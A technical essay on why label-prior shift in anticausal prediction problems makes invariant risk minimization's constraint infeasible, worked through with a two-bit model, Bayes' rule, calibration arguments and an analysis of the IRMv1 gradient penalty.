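# Label-prior shift in anticausal problems and why it breaks invariant risk minimization

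## Causal direction, environments and the invariance objective

Label-prior shift is a change in how common each class is between data sources, while the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. It arises mainly in anticausal problems, which are prediction tasks where the label is a cause of the features. For example, a disease causes the symptoms a doctor uses to diagnose it, and an epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources so that it might also work on a new one. It searches for features on which a single predictor is optimal in every source. Under label-prior shift, even a perfectly stable symptom can fail this requirement, because the probability of the disease given the symptom depends on how common the disease is.

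### Environments and spurious features

Supervised learning predicts a label Y from features X, such as pixels, test results or words. The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimization, pools all the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. This works well as long as future data come from the same distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, uses a classifier for cows and camels to illustrate what can happen when they don't. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore do well in training by labeling green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

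Invariant risk minimization requires a record of where each example came from. An environment is one source of data, such as a country, a hospital or a year, with its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y), where e indexes the environment. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, against 90% from another. Pasture goes with cows in both countries, but the strength of the association differs, which suggests that the association may not hold elsewhere. A feature whose relation to the label changes across environments in this way is called a spurious feature. The common practice of shuffling all the pictures into one dataset hides this difference between countries.

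The risk R_e(f) of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss on examples from P_e. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor whose worst risk over a large set of environments, including unseen ones, is as low as possible. The learner only has the training environments, so they rely on an assumption about causes to connect these to the rest.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) sort prediction tasks by causal direction. Predicting how a cell will splice a gene from the genomic sequence is causal, since the sequence is an input to the splicing machinery and the splicing pattern is the output. Recognizing a handwritten digit is anticausal on their account, because the intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement, which produces the image. Other researchers dispute whether the label of an image is its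 cause or an annotator's response to it.

von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, write the two cases as structural equations, which are assignments describing how nature generates each variable. In slightly simplified notation, causal prediction has the form

X := N_X,  Y := f_Y(X, N_Y)

and anticausal prediction has the form

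Y := N_Y,  X := f_X(Y, N_X).

The N terms are independent noise and represent everything the model leaves out. In the second pair, the label comes from noise alone, so none of the features helps cause it. Many real tasks mix the two causal directions. For example, a diagnostic model may use a patient's age and smoking habits, which are possible causes of a disease, as well as symptoms and scan results, which are effects of it.

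Causal direction matters because of an assumption called the principle of independent mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues state, for one cause and one effect, that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about the distribution P(cause), and vice versa. A change in one is therefore no reason to expect a change in the other. For instance, the splicing machinery may be much the same across species whose genomes differ a great deal. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes probably differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be similar because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature need not be similar, since it depends on each country's altitudes.

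"Independent" here describes the two distributions, and the variables themselves are of course strongly related. Applied to prediction, the principle gives a different pair of separately changeable parts in each direction:

- In a causal problem P(X) and P(Y | X) can change separately. A new population of inputs is no reason to doubt the rule that links them to the label.
- In an anticausal problem P(Y) and P(X | Y) can change separately. The posterior P(Y | X), which is what a classifier estimates, is a mixture of both.

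Bayes' rule makes the mixture explicit:

P_e(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P_e(Y) / P_e(X).

If the class prior P_e(Y) changes, the posterior P_e(Y | X) generally changes too, even though the mechanism P(X | Y) stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X | Y) first in anticausal problems and deriving the posterior from it.

The principle is a substantive but fairly modest assumption about the world. It does not guarantee that a mechanism stays fixed. For example, a new camera changes how cows look in photographs, and so changes P(X | Y), without changing how common cows are.

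### Covariate shift and label-prior shift

Each causal direction has a corresponding simple shift. When X causes Y, it is covariate shift, in which P_e(X) changes across environments while P(Y | X) stays fixed. When Y causes X, it is label-prior shift (also called label shift, prior shift or target shift), in which P_e(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed.

Under covariate shift the old posterior is still correct, and the only problem is that, as Schölkopf and colleagues warn, a predictor fitted to finite data may be accurate where the old inputs were dense but inaccurate where the new inputs are dense. Label-prior shift makes the old posterior wrong for the new environment, so it has to be recomputed by multiplying P(X | Y) by the new class prior and normalizing.

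Class frequencies are not enough to distinguish covariate shift from label-prior shift, because they usually change under both. A hospital with older patients will see more heart disease even if the risk at each age is the same as everywhere else. If age is the feature, this is covariate shift, and it raises the proportion of positive labels. An epidemic also raises that proportion, but it is label-prior shift, because the distribution of symptoms among the sick and among the healthy stays the same.

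### Three things that can stay the same

Methods that train on several environments mostly work by finding a representation φ(X), a function of the features that keeps some information and discards the rest. They differ in what they want to hold constant. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, set out the main candidates, of which three concern probability distributions. For every pair of environments e and e′:

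- Posterior invariance: P_e(Y | φ(X)) = P_e′(Y | φ(X)). Two animals with the same represented features are equally likely to be cows, whichever country the pictures come from.
- Class-conditional invariance: P_e(φ(X) | Y) = P_e′(φ(X) | Y). The represented features of cows have the same distribution in every country, and so do those of camels.
- Marginal invariance: P_e(φ(X)) = P_e′(φ(X)). Someone who saw only the represented features, without labels, could not tell one country's collection from another's.

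Class-conditional invariance is the natural notion in the anticausal setting because it concerns the output of the mechanism that runs from label to features. Wang and Veitch stress that the different notions of invariance often contradict one another. These notions are easy to confuse because they largely agree when the class prior is the same in every environment. In that case, a representation with class-conditional invariance has the same joint distribution with the label in every environment, since that joint distribution is P(φ(X) | Y) times P(Y). Posterior and marginal invariance then follow. This argument fails when the prior varies.

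### The IRM problem and its practical form

IRM pursues posterior invariance, by way of the predictor's loss. Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation φ and a classifier w that acts on it, and pose a constrained optimization problem:

minimize over φ and w:  Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ)

subject to:  w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v ∘ φ) for every training environment e.

The sum runs over the training environments, and w ∘ φ means "apply φ to the features, then w to the result". The symbol v stands for any rival classifier on the same representation, and argmin denotes the set of classifiers with the lowest risk. The first line rewards accurate prediction. The second allows a representation only if a single w is the best possible classifier on it in each environment separately. Without the second line, the problem would be empirical risk minimization with equally weighted environments.

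The loss function links the objective to posterior invariance. Under squared error, the best prediction at a given value h of the representation is the conditional mean of the label, E_e[Y | φ(X) = h], and under logistic loss it is a fixed function of that mean. One classifier can therefore be optimal in every environment exactly when, for each h, the conditional mean is the same in all environments where h occurs. For a binary label, the mean determines the posterior, so this condition is equivalent to posterior invariance at every h that occurs in more than one environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the equivalence requires φ and w to range over all functions, which no practical implementation fully achieves.

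The problem is also hard to solve directly, because checking the constraint for one candidate φ means solving a separate minimization in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with an objective they call IRMv1:

minimize over φ:  Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is reduced to a single number that multiplies it. We can fix w at 1 because any rescaling of w can be undone by the opposite rescaling of φ. The gradient ∇_w R_e(w · φ) is the rate at which the risk in environment e changes as w moves away from 1. If slightly inflating or shrinking all the predictions would lower the risk in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, and the objective adds a penalty proportional to its square, with weight λ. At λ = 0 only the empirical risk remains, and a large λ forces the gradients towards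 zero.

The penalty tests only whether rescaling a predictor would improve it, whereas the exact constraint tests whether any other function of φ(X) would do better. The two can therefore accept different predictors, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

### What the causal argument allows to change

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor that is optimal in two or three training environments should also work in a new one if it relies on the causes of the label. In their first example, a feature X1 causes Y, and Y causes a second feature X2. Y equals X1 plus noise, and X2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance σ² of both X1 and the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression on both features gives X2 a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression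 on X1 alone gives X1 a weight of exactly 1 in both. Only the regression on X1 meets the invariance requirement while still predicting anything. It is also the only safe one, because a new environment might set X2 to a million, and any rule that puts weight on X2 would then be wildly wrong.

In the general version, a valid environment may change the equations for the features in any way that keeps the causal graph free of loops, and may change the amount of noise in Y within a finite range. It may not change E[Y | Pa(Y)], the expected label given its direct causes, or "parents". According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and that predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk.

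In a purely anticausal problem, Y := N_Y and the label has no parents among the features. A predictor restricted to the causes of the label therefore has no features to use and can only predict the constant E[Y]. With no parents to condition on, the validity condition reduces to requiring that E[Y] be equal in all environments, which for a binary label means equal class priors. Label-prior shift is therefore an invalid change under the original definition, and the theory's guarantees do not cover it.

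Wang and Veitch make a broader version of this point. They argue that IRM and several related approaches rule out cases where Y causes X, because they model environments as interventions on any variable except the label. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, since an anticausal model can satisfy that definition. But environments can then change every feature arbitrarily, so no useful predictor remains invariant across them.

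Arjovsky and colleagues did not mean to confine IRM to causal problems. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom mentions predicting a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray as a possibly anticausal task and expects that searching for invariance may help. In such cases the hope has to rest on weaker grounds than the theorem about causes, presumably that real environments change only some of the features and that the constraint will select the ones they do not change.

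### The two-bit model

The smallest setting in which to examine that hope has a label and two features, each taking the value −1 or +1. In environment e:

- Y = +1 with probability π_e, and −1 otherwise.
- X1 = Y with probability 0.75, in every environment.
- X2 = Y with probability 1 − β_e, which varies with the environment.

Given Y, the errors in X1 and X2 are independent. X1 is the stable feature and X2 the spurious one. Strictly, a change in π_e is a label-prior shift only with respect to X1, because P_e(X2 | Y) changes with β_e.

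Kamath and colleagues devised the model, with π_e fixed at 0.5, as an abstraction of Colored MNIST, a test problem from Arjovsky and colleagues. Colored MNIST gives each image of a handwritten digit a binary label (0–4 against 5–9) and a colour, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The two classes are about equally common in all three environments.

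In the abstract version, X1 represents the digit's shape and X2 its colour. At the training values β_e = 0.1 and 0.2, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and Kamath and colleagues calculate that empirical risk minimization produces a predictor whose sign always matches X2. At β_e = 0.9 this predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its squared loss there (with the customary factor of one half) is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. When X1 = +1, the probability that Y = +1 is 0.75 in both training environments, whereas when X2 = +1 it is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. IRM's constraint therefore excludes X2, as intended, and the resulting predictor, 0.5 · X1, has a loss of 0.375 in every environment, including β_e = 0.9, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

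Wang and Veitch then let the class prior vary. Their version has four training environments and a balanced test environment:

| Environment | π_e | β_e |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Training 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Training 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Training 4 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Test | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The mechanism behind X1 is unchanged, and a predictor that follows X1 alone would still be right 75% of the time in the test environment.

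The balanced version could reveal little about the role of causal direction. If Y is a fair coin and X1 a copy of it with 25% errors, the pair has the same joint distribution as when X1 is the fair coin and Y the faulty copy. Wang and Veitch point out that the original two-bit problem can therefore be read either as anticausal or as a case where X1 causes Y. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly noted that a method that matches feature distributions within each class could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, partly because the class frequencies never change. Once π_e varies, P(X1 | Y) stays at 0.75 but P_e(Y | X1) changes.

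## How changing class frequencies rule out the right features

Under label-prior shift, a stable feature gives the same evidence about the label in every environment, but the correct probability of the label still changes with the class prior, as given by Bayes' rule. A stable feature can therefore satisfy IRM's exact constraint under this shift only if it predicts the label perfectly.

### The log-odds of the label

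The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a representation φ has class-conditional invariance, and write h for the event that φ(X) takes a particular value. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of each label at h. Both posteriors have the same denominator, P_e(h), so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

P_e(Y = +1 | h) / P_e(Y = −1 | h) = [P(h | Y = +1) / P(h | Y = −1)] · [π_e / (1 − π_e)].

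Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of Y = +1 given h = log [P(h | Y = +1) / P(h | Y = −1)] + log [π_e / (1 − π_e)].

The first term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how often h occurs with each label. Only the second term changes between environments, and it does not depend on h. A change in the class prior therefore adds the same constant to the log-odds of every example, which leaves their order from least to most likely to be positive unchanged. Under logistic loss the best prediction is the log-odds, as Kamath and colleagues point out, so the best classifiers in two environments differ only in their intercept. IRM, however, requires the same classifier, including the intercept, to be optimal in every environment.

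In the two-bit model, X1 matches the label 75% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 3 when X1 = +1 and 1/3 when X1 = −1. If π = 0.9, the prior odds are 9. The posterior odds are then 27 when X1 = +1 and 3 when X1 = −1, or probabilities of 0.964 and 0.75. If π = 0.1, the prior odds are 1/9, and the same two observations give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.036. The most accurate classifier on X1 therefore always predicts +1 when π = 0.9 and always predicts −1 when π = 0.1. X1 is equally informative in both environments, but a likelihood ratio of 3 is too small to outweigh prior odds of 9 to 1 in either direction.

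### Why stable features fail the constraint

The formula implies the following lemma. Suppose that φ has class-conditional invariance and that two environments have different class priors, both strictly between 0 and 1. Then φ has posterior invariance only if it separates the classes perfectly, meaning that no value of φ(X) occurs with both labels.

To prove it, suppose some value h occurs with both labels. Then h occurs in both environments, and its likelihood ratio is finite and positive. The log-odds at h differ between the environments by the difference in prior log-odds, which is not zero, so the posterior at h differs too. For a continuous representation, the same argument applies to probability densities. Conversely, if φ separates the classes perfectly, the posterior is always 0 or 1 and the prior has no effect on it.

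A symptom that every patient with the disease has, and nobody else has, would therefore pass. Under logistic loss, however, the best log-odds in this case are infinite, so no classifier attains them. Kamath and colleagues instead require only that, for any tolerance, a single classifier come within that tolerance of the lowest possible risk in every environment.

Features that nearly separate the classes still violate the exact constraint, but the violation may hardly matter because the posterior barely changes. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, it is about 0.99999 at π = 0.9 and 0.999 at π = 0.1. The conflict is most serious for features like X1 that provide useful but moderate evidence.

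A constant representation also fails. It discards all the features, so it trivially has class-conditional invariance, but its best prediction depends on the class frequency, which changes. Under squared error, the best constant is 2π_e − 1, which is 0.8 in one environment and −0.8 in the other. Invariance methods therefore can't use their usual fallback of discarding information until what remains is stable.

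With more than two classes, the formula holds for each pair of labels, with the ratio of their frequencies in place of π_e / (1 − π_e). Posterior invariance therefore only requires that classes the representation confuses, such as cats and dogs, keep their relative frequencies. If the representation never confuses an animal with a vehicle, the ratio of animals to vehicles can change freely.

If the prior odds rise ninefold and the posterior stays the same, the likelihood ratio must have fallen to a ninth of its old value. So when the prior changes, a feature satisfies the constraint only if its distributions within the classes change by exactly enough to offset it. This happens naturally when the feature causes the label. In the heart disease example, both the sick and the healthy patients at the hospital are older, which is why the risk at each age can stay the same. In an anticausal problem,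 the principle of independent mechanisms gives no reason to expect such an offset.

### No feasible representation in the two-bit model

The lemma applies only to representations with class-conditional invariance, so some representation that uses the spurious feature X2 might still satisfy the constraint by coincidence. In the two-bit model we can check every case.

In this example, the high-prior environment has β = 0.1 and π = 0.9, and the low-prior environment has β = 0.2 and π = 0.1. These are the first two training environments of Wang and Veitch, with the names of the two labels swapped. There are only four possible inputs, and all that matters about a representation is which of them it merges, so each representation can be treated as a partition of the inputs into groups. A representation is feasible only if every group has the same posterior in both environments.

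The prior odds are 9 in the high-prior environment and 1/9 in the low-prior one. A group of inputs can therefore have equal posterior odds in both only if its likelihood ratio is 81 times as large in the low-prior environment. Only X2 can change this ratio, because the distribution of X1 given the label is fixed. Given Y = +1, the probability that X2 = +1 goes from 0.9 to 0.8, a factor of 8/9, and the probability that X2 = −1 goes from 0.1 to 0.2, a factor of 2. The probability of any group given Y = +1 therefore changes by a factor between 8/9 and 2. The same limits apply given Y = −1. The likelihood ratio is the quotient of these two probabilities, so it can increase by a factor of at most 2 ÷ (8/9) = 2.25. This is far short of 81, so no representation is feasible.

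The posteriors for the main groups show how large the gaps are:

| Group of inputs | P(Y = +1), high-prior environment | P(Y = +1), low-prior environment |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | 0.996 | 0.571 |
| X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | 0.750 | 0.077 |
| X1 = −1, X2 = +1 | 0.964 | 0.129 |
| X1 = −1, X2 = −1 | 0.250 | 0.009 |
| X1 = +1 | 0.964 | 0.250 |
| X1 = −1 | 0.750 | 0.036 |
| X2 = +1 | 0.988 | 0.308 |
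| X2 = −1 | 0.500 | 0.027 |
| X1 = X2 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| All inputs | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Kamath and colleagues made the corresponding list for equal priors. The four inputs have 15 non-empty subsets, and the expected label does not depend on β for five of them: the two subsets that each fix a value of X1, the subset where X1 and X2 agree, the subset where they disagree, and the full set. These leave two feasible predictors, one based on X1 and one that always predicts zero. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected label depends on β for all 15 subsets.

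A large shift shortens the proof but isn't necessary. If the priors differ at all, posterior invariance requires the likelihood ratios of all groups in a partition to change by the same factor, which cannot be 1. None of the 15 possible partitions meets this requirement with β at 0.1 and 0.2. For the constant representation, X1 and the product X1 · X2, the likelihood ratios don't change. In every other partition, one group's ratio rises while another's falls. Adding training environments cannot help, because each one only adds constraints.

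The proof relies on all four inputs occurring in both environments. Real environments often differ in ways that identify them, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of each X-ray. A representation that includes the mark never takes the same value in two hospitals, so the constraint holds automatically. The classifier can then learn a separate rule, with its own class prior, for each hospital, and it can also use spurious features. Including the mark satisfies the constraint even when the priors are equal, but under label-prior shift it may be the only way to do so. The resulting classifier has no rule for a new hospital with a different mark.

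### A robust predictor that the constraint excludes

The feasible set is empty even though a good predictor exists. Under squared error (with the factor of one half), the predictor 0.5 · X1 has a loss of 0.125 when X1 matches the label and 1.125 when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.375 for both positive and negative examples, so the class prior has no effect on it, and neither does β.

This is also the lowest possible worst-case loss if π and β can take any value. When π = 0.5 and β = 0.5, X2 is a coin flip that carries no information, and no predictor can do better than 0.375. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case loss of at least 0.375, and 0.5 · X1 achieves this minimum. That makes 0.5 · X1 the right answer by the standard that Arjovsky and colleagues set themselves, which is the lowest possible worst risk over a family of environments.

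IRM's constraint excludes this classifier because it is not the best use of X1 in each environment taken separately. At π = 0.9, predicting 0.93 when X1 = +1 and 0.5 when X1 = −1 would reduce the loss to about 0.16. That rule would do badly at π = 0.1, but the constraint tests only whether some other classifier on the same representation has a lower risk within a single environment. This test agrees with the worst-case standard when the best classifier is the same in every environment, but not under label-prior shift.

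The exact constraint also excludes predictors that fall only slightly short of the minimum loss. If the priors are 0.50 and 0.51, the predictor 0.5 · X1 is infeasible even though its loss is within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible on X1 in both environments. Kamath and colleagues suggest allowing the risk in each environment to exceed its minimum by a small amount ε, but leave open how to do this in practice. Such a tolerance would accommodate small prior shifts, but at π = 0.9 the loss of 0.5 · X1 exceeds the minimum by 0.21, and a tolerance that large would also admit many undesirable predictors.

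### The zero predictor

The argument so far allows the classifier w to be any function of the representation. Practical versions of IRM often restrict w to linear functions without an intercept, and the zero representation, φ(X) = 0 for every input, is then always feasible. Every w outputs zero on it, so within each environment all choices of w have the same risk and are trivially optimal. With an intercept, w could output the best constant for each environment, and those constants would differ.

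Whether the feasible set is empty or contains only useless solutions can therefore depend on a detail of the parametrization. The zero predictor has a squared loss of 0.5 in every environment, whereas the best constant at π = 0.9 has a loss of 0.18, as does the best constant at π = 0.1. Under logistic loss, the zero predictor assigns every patient a 50% probability of disease, even where 90% have it. IRMv1 also permits the zero predictor, since its gradient penalty is zero there, although the penalty permits other solutions too.

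Kamath and colleagues found that small inaccuracies can produce the same outcome even with balanced classes. In their example, X1 has an error rate of exactly 0.25 in three environments, and the linear form of IRM finds the predictor based on X1. When they changed the error rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and slightly perturbed β to imitate sampling noise, linear IRM chose the zero predictor. Sampling noise also affects class frequencies, so the observed priors will rarely match exactly even when the true priors are equal. An exact constraint is therefore too strict on finite data, even without label-prior shift.

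### How widely the problem applies

Wang and Veitch state that in anticausal problems, typically no representation satisfies IRM's constraint, because of prior shift. They expect this because, in their model, a hidden variable influences both the label and a spurious factor, and environments differ only in the distribution of this variable. Their motivating example is a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, where the lighting in the room affects the picture and may be associated with the patient's condition. A change in the hidden variable's distribution changes the association between lighting and disease. Since the hidden variable also influences the disease, the same change will usually alter how common the disease is.

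This typically holds, but there are exceptions. The priors may be equal across environments, as in Colored MNIST, or the features may separate the classes perfectly. A spurious feature could also offset the prior by coincidence. The two-bit proof rules this out for the two-bit model, but not for every model.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" hints at the difficulty in its closing dialogue, where a student recalls a lecture in which Schölkopf said that P(Y | X) is often invariant when X causes Y and often varies when X is an effect of Y. The paper then suggests that many supervised tasks amount to predicting an annotator's label from an image, which would make them causal. That defence does not help when the label is something, such as a disease, that exists before anyone records it.

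A hidden cause can create a similar problem even when the change counts as valid under IRM's original definition. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) considers an unobserved variable U that influences the label, such as exposure to a virus. If exposure becomes more common, the expected label given U stays the same, so the condition on the label's direct causes still holds. But a classifier given only indirect signs of exposure has to average over U, and the weights in that average change. The best predictor from the observed features can therefore change even though every causal mechanism stays the same. The theorem about causes does not prevent this, because U is not among the features.

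### Analyses that hold the class prior fixed

Some work on IRM uses anticausal models and still finds an invariant predictor. The reason is usually an assumption about the class prior. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a clear example. In their model, nature first draws a label that is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The label then generates two sets of features with normal distributions:

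z_c ~ N(Y · μ_c, σ_c² I),  z_e ~ N(Y · μ_e, σ_e² I).

The distribution of z_c given the label is the same in every environment, while the mean and variance of z_e depend on the environment. The learner sees an unknown function of z_c and z_e and can, in principle, recover both from it.

For two normal distributions with opposite means and the same variance, the log-likelihood ratio is linear in the features. The log-odds of the label given z_c are therefore

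(2μ_c / σ_c²) · z_c + log [η / (1 − η)],

where the dot denotes the inner product. This is the earlier formula again, with the evidence in the first term and the prior in the second. Both terms are constant only because η has no environment index. Rosenfeld and colleagues list η explicitly among the parameters that do not change, and their "optimal invariant predictor" includes the intercept log [η / (1 − η)].

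If η varied, the intercept would change but the slope would not. Suppose z_c is a single number with μ_c = 1 and σ_c² = 1. The best decision threshold is 0 when the classes are balanced, about −1.1 when η = 0.9, and about +1.1 when η = 0.1, so no threshold is optimal in all three cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in a linear version of the model, IRM recovers the optimal invariant predictor whenever there are more training environments than dimensions of z_e. If η varied, no such predictor would exist, however many environments were available.

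The fixed prior also explains their remark that causation in the model could just as easily run from z_c to the label. As in the balanced two-bit model, only a varying prior would distinguish the two directions.

Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately make the same restriction in their experiments. Their anticausal task is classifying film plot descriptions as thriller or romance, assuming that the genre shapes the text. They kept the two genres equally common in every environment and added shortcuts whose association with the genre varied in training and reversed in the test data. When the label itself generated the shortcut, IRMv1 reached 72.8% test accuracy, compared with 14.7% for ordinary training. IRMv1 also outperformed ordinary training with the two other kinds of shortcut they tried. This is good evidence that an anticausal direction alone does not make IRM fail. As they acknowledge,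 it does not show that IRM works under label-prior shift, where the best predictor differs between environments by Bayes' rule.

### The same result as a statement about calibration

A probabilistic classifier is calibrated in an environment if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies there. For example, of the patients it gives a 90% chance of disease, 90% should have the disease. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) connects invariance to calibration in every environment. This is a stronger condition than calibration on the pooled data. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.9 for a group of patients, but the true frequency is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. If the group includes equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the errors cancel in the pooled data, even though the classifier is miscalibrated in both hospitals.

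A classifier can be calibrated in every environment exactly when some representation has posterior invariance. If P_e(Y = +1 | φ(X)) is the same function in every environment, a classifier that outputs this function is calibrated everywhere. Conversely, if a classifier is calibrated everywhere, its output is a representation with posterior invariance.

This gives a second proof of the lemma, using only averages. Let f be a classifier built on a representation with class-conditional invariance. Let a be its average predicted probability of Y = +1 among positive examples, and b its average among negative ones. Neither changes across environments, so its overall average prediction is

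π_e · a + (1 − π_e) · b.

Calibration requires this expression to equal π_e, the actual frequency of positive labels. The expression is linear in π_e, so if it equals π_e at two different values, it must do so at every value. Setting π_e to 1 and then to 0 gives a = 1 and b = 0. The classifier must therefore separate the classes perfectly, assigning probability 1 to every positive example and 0 to every negative one.

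For X1, the classifier calibrated at π = 0.5 predicts either 0.75 or 0.25. Its average prediction is 0.6 when 90% of labels are positive and 0.4 when 10% are. Both averages move toward the true rate, but not nearly far enough. Someone who used these probabilities to allocate hospital beds would provide far too few in the first case and far too many in the second.

Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated across several environments is free of spurious correlations. In their setting, the environment does not directly influence the label, and the class prior is fixed. A classifier that always predicts the class frequency is then calibrated in every environment, so at least one solution exists. When the priors differ, that classifier is no longer calibrated in every environment, and there may be no calibrated classifier for the theorem to apply to.

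## What the practical gradient penalty does

Under label-prior shift, the exact constraint usually has no solution, but training with IRMv1 always returns a predictor. The gradient penalty can be zero for a good predictor that the exact constraint excludes, and zero or nearly zero for a predictor that relies on a spurious feature.

### What rescaling can detect

Under logistic loss (also called cross-entropy), an example has loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m = Y · f(X) is positive when the prediction has the right sign. Multiplying every prediction by w and differentiating the risk at w = 1 gives

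G_e(f) = −E_e[ m / (1 + e^m) ].

Correct predictions make this number more negative, because inflating them would lower their loss, and wrong predictions make it more positive. Averaging over positive and negative examples separately splits it into two class gradients:

G_e(f) = π_e · g₊ + (1 − π_e) · g₋.

If f uses only class-conditionally invariant features, g₊ and g₋ are the same in every environment. G_e is then a straight line in π_e, so it can be zero at two different class priors only if g₊ and g₋ are both zero. This means 1 has to be the best multiplier for the positive examples alone and for the negative examples alone.

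In the two-bit model, the predictor X1 · log 3 satisfies this condition. Among positive examples, 75% have X1 = +1 and a margin of log 3, and each contributes −(log 3)/4 to the gradient. The other 25% have a margin of −log 3, and each contributes +3(log 3)/4. The weighted sum is

−0.75 · (log 3)/4 + 0.25 · 3(log 3)/4 = 0.

The negative examples give the same result by symmetry, so the penalty is zero at every class prior. The same cancellation occurs for 0.5 · X1 under squared error.

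IRMv1 accepts a stable predictor that the exact constraint excludes, because the multiplier can rescale f but cannot add an intercept. At π = 0.9, the best classifier on X1 adds log 9 to every output, which lowers the loss from 0.562 to 0.277. Rescaling can't do this, since it moves the outputs log 3 and −log 3 in opposite directions. The gradient with respect to an added constant equals the average predicted probability minus the frequency of positives. For X1 · log 3, it is −0.3 at π = 0.9 and +0.3 at π = 0.1, so a penalty that included this gradient would penalize the predictor.

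### Unequal error rates

The cancellation also relies on X1 having the same error rate in both classes. Suppose instead that X1 is a medical test that is positive for 90% of sick patients and negative for 60% of healthy ones. With balanced classes, the correct log-odds of sickness are log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 after a positive result and log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 after a negative one.

For this predictor, the class gradients are about −0.071 for the sick and +0.071 for the healthy. They cancel at π = 0.5, where the predictor is optimal. At π = 0.9 the overall gradient is −0.057, and at π = 0.1 it is +0.057. IRMv1 therefore penalizes the predictor, even though the test works equally well in both environments. The squared gradient is about 0.003, but practitioners often multiply it by a very large λ. With λ = 10⁶, a value that Kamath and colleagues use to compare models, the penalty is about 3,200 per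 environment, while the loss is around 0.5.

A different predictor based on the same test has zero penalty. It outputs 0.55 after a positive result and −2.05 after a negative one, which makes both class gradients zero. These are the correct log-odds for a class prior of about 44%, which depends only on the test's error rates and not on how common the disease is in either environment. The predictor's average loss over the two environments is 0.551, compared with 0.545 for the balanced log-odds. In this example, IRMv1 would therefore distort the predictor a little but still use the test.

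### An experiment where IRMv1 keeps the spurious feature

A penalty on a single multiplier can also be zero for predictors that are not invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged. They expected the risk term in the objective to eliminate such predictors, but left open whether the two terms together would eliminate all of them.

Wang and Veitch report an experiment in which one apparently did. They trained IRMv1 on the four environments of their two-bit model with varying class priors. Their parameter γ, which sets the class frequencies, was 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 in turn. Under logistic loss, IRMv1 produced these outputs:

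| | X2 = +1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 2.53 | −0.93 |
| X1 = −1 | −0.08 | −3.19 |

A predictor that used only X1 would give the same output across each row. Here, changing X2 moves the output by more than 3, and changing X1 moves it by at most 2.6. The output is positive only when both features are +1. In the balanced test environment, where X2 is wrong 90% of the time, only 7.5% of positive examples have both features at +1, so the predictor labels nearly all positives as negative. Its accuracy is 42.5%, compared with 75% for a predictor that follows X1.

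Wang and Veitch attribute the failure to prior shift and say that squared loss gives similar results. They also chose the error rate of X1 to avoid a separate weakness of IRMv1, which occurs even with balanced classes.

### How the penalty can miss a spurious feature

The calculation below, which is not in Wang and Veitch's paper, shows a possible mechanism using only the first two environments. Assuming γ is the probability that Y = +1, it compares the paper's IRMv1 outputs with X1 · log 3 and with the best predictor on the pooled data from those two environments.

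| | IRMv1 outputs | Pooled training | X1 · log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at X1 = +1, X2 = +1 | 2.53 | 2.64 | 1.10 |
| Output at X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | −0.93 | −0.90 | 1.10 |
| Output at X1 = −1, X2 = +1 | −0.08 | 0.45 | −1.10 |
| Output at X1 = −1, X2 = −1 | −3.19 | −3.10 | −1.10 |
| Gradient in environment 1 | 0.000 | −0.039 | 0 |
| Gradient in environment 2 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.352 | 0.562 |
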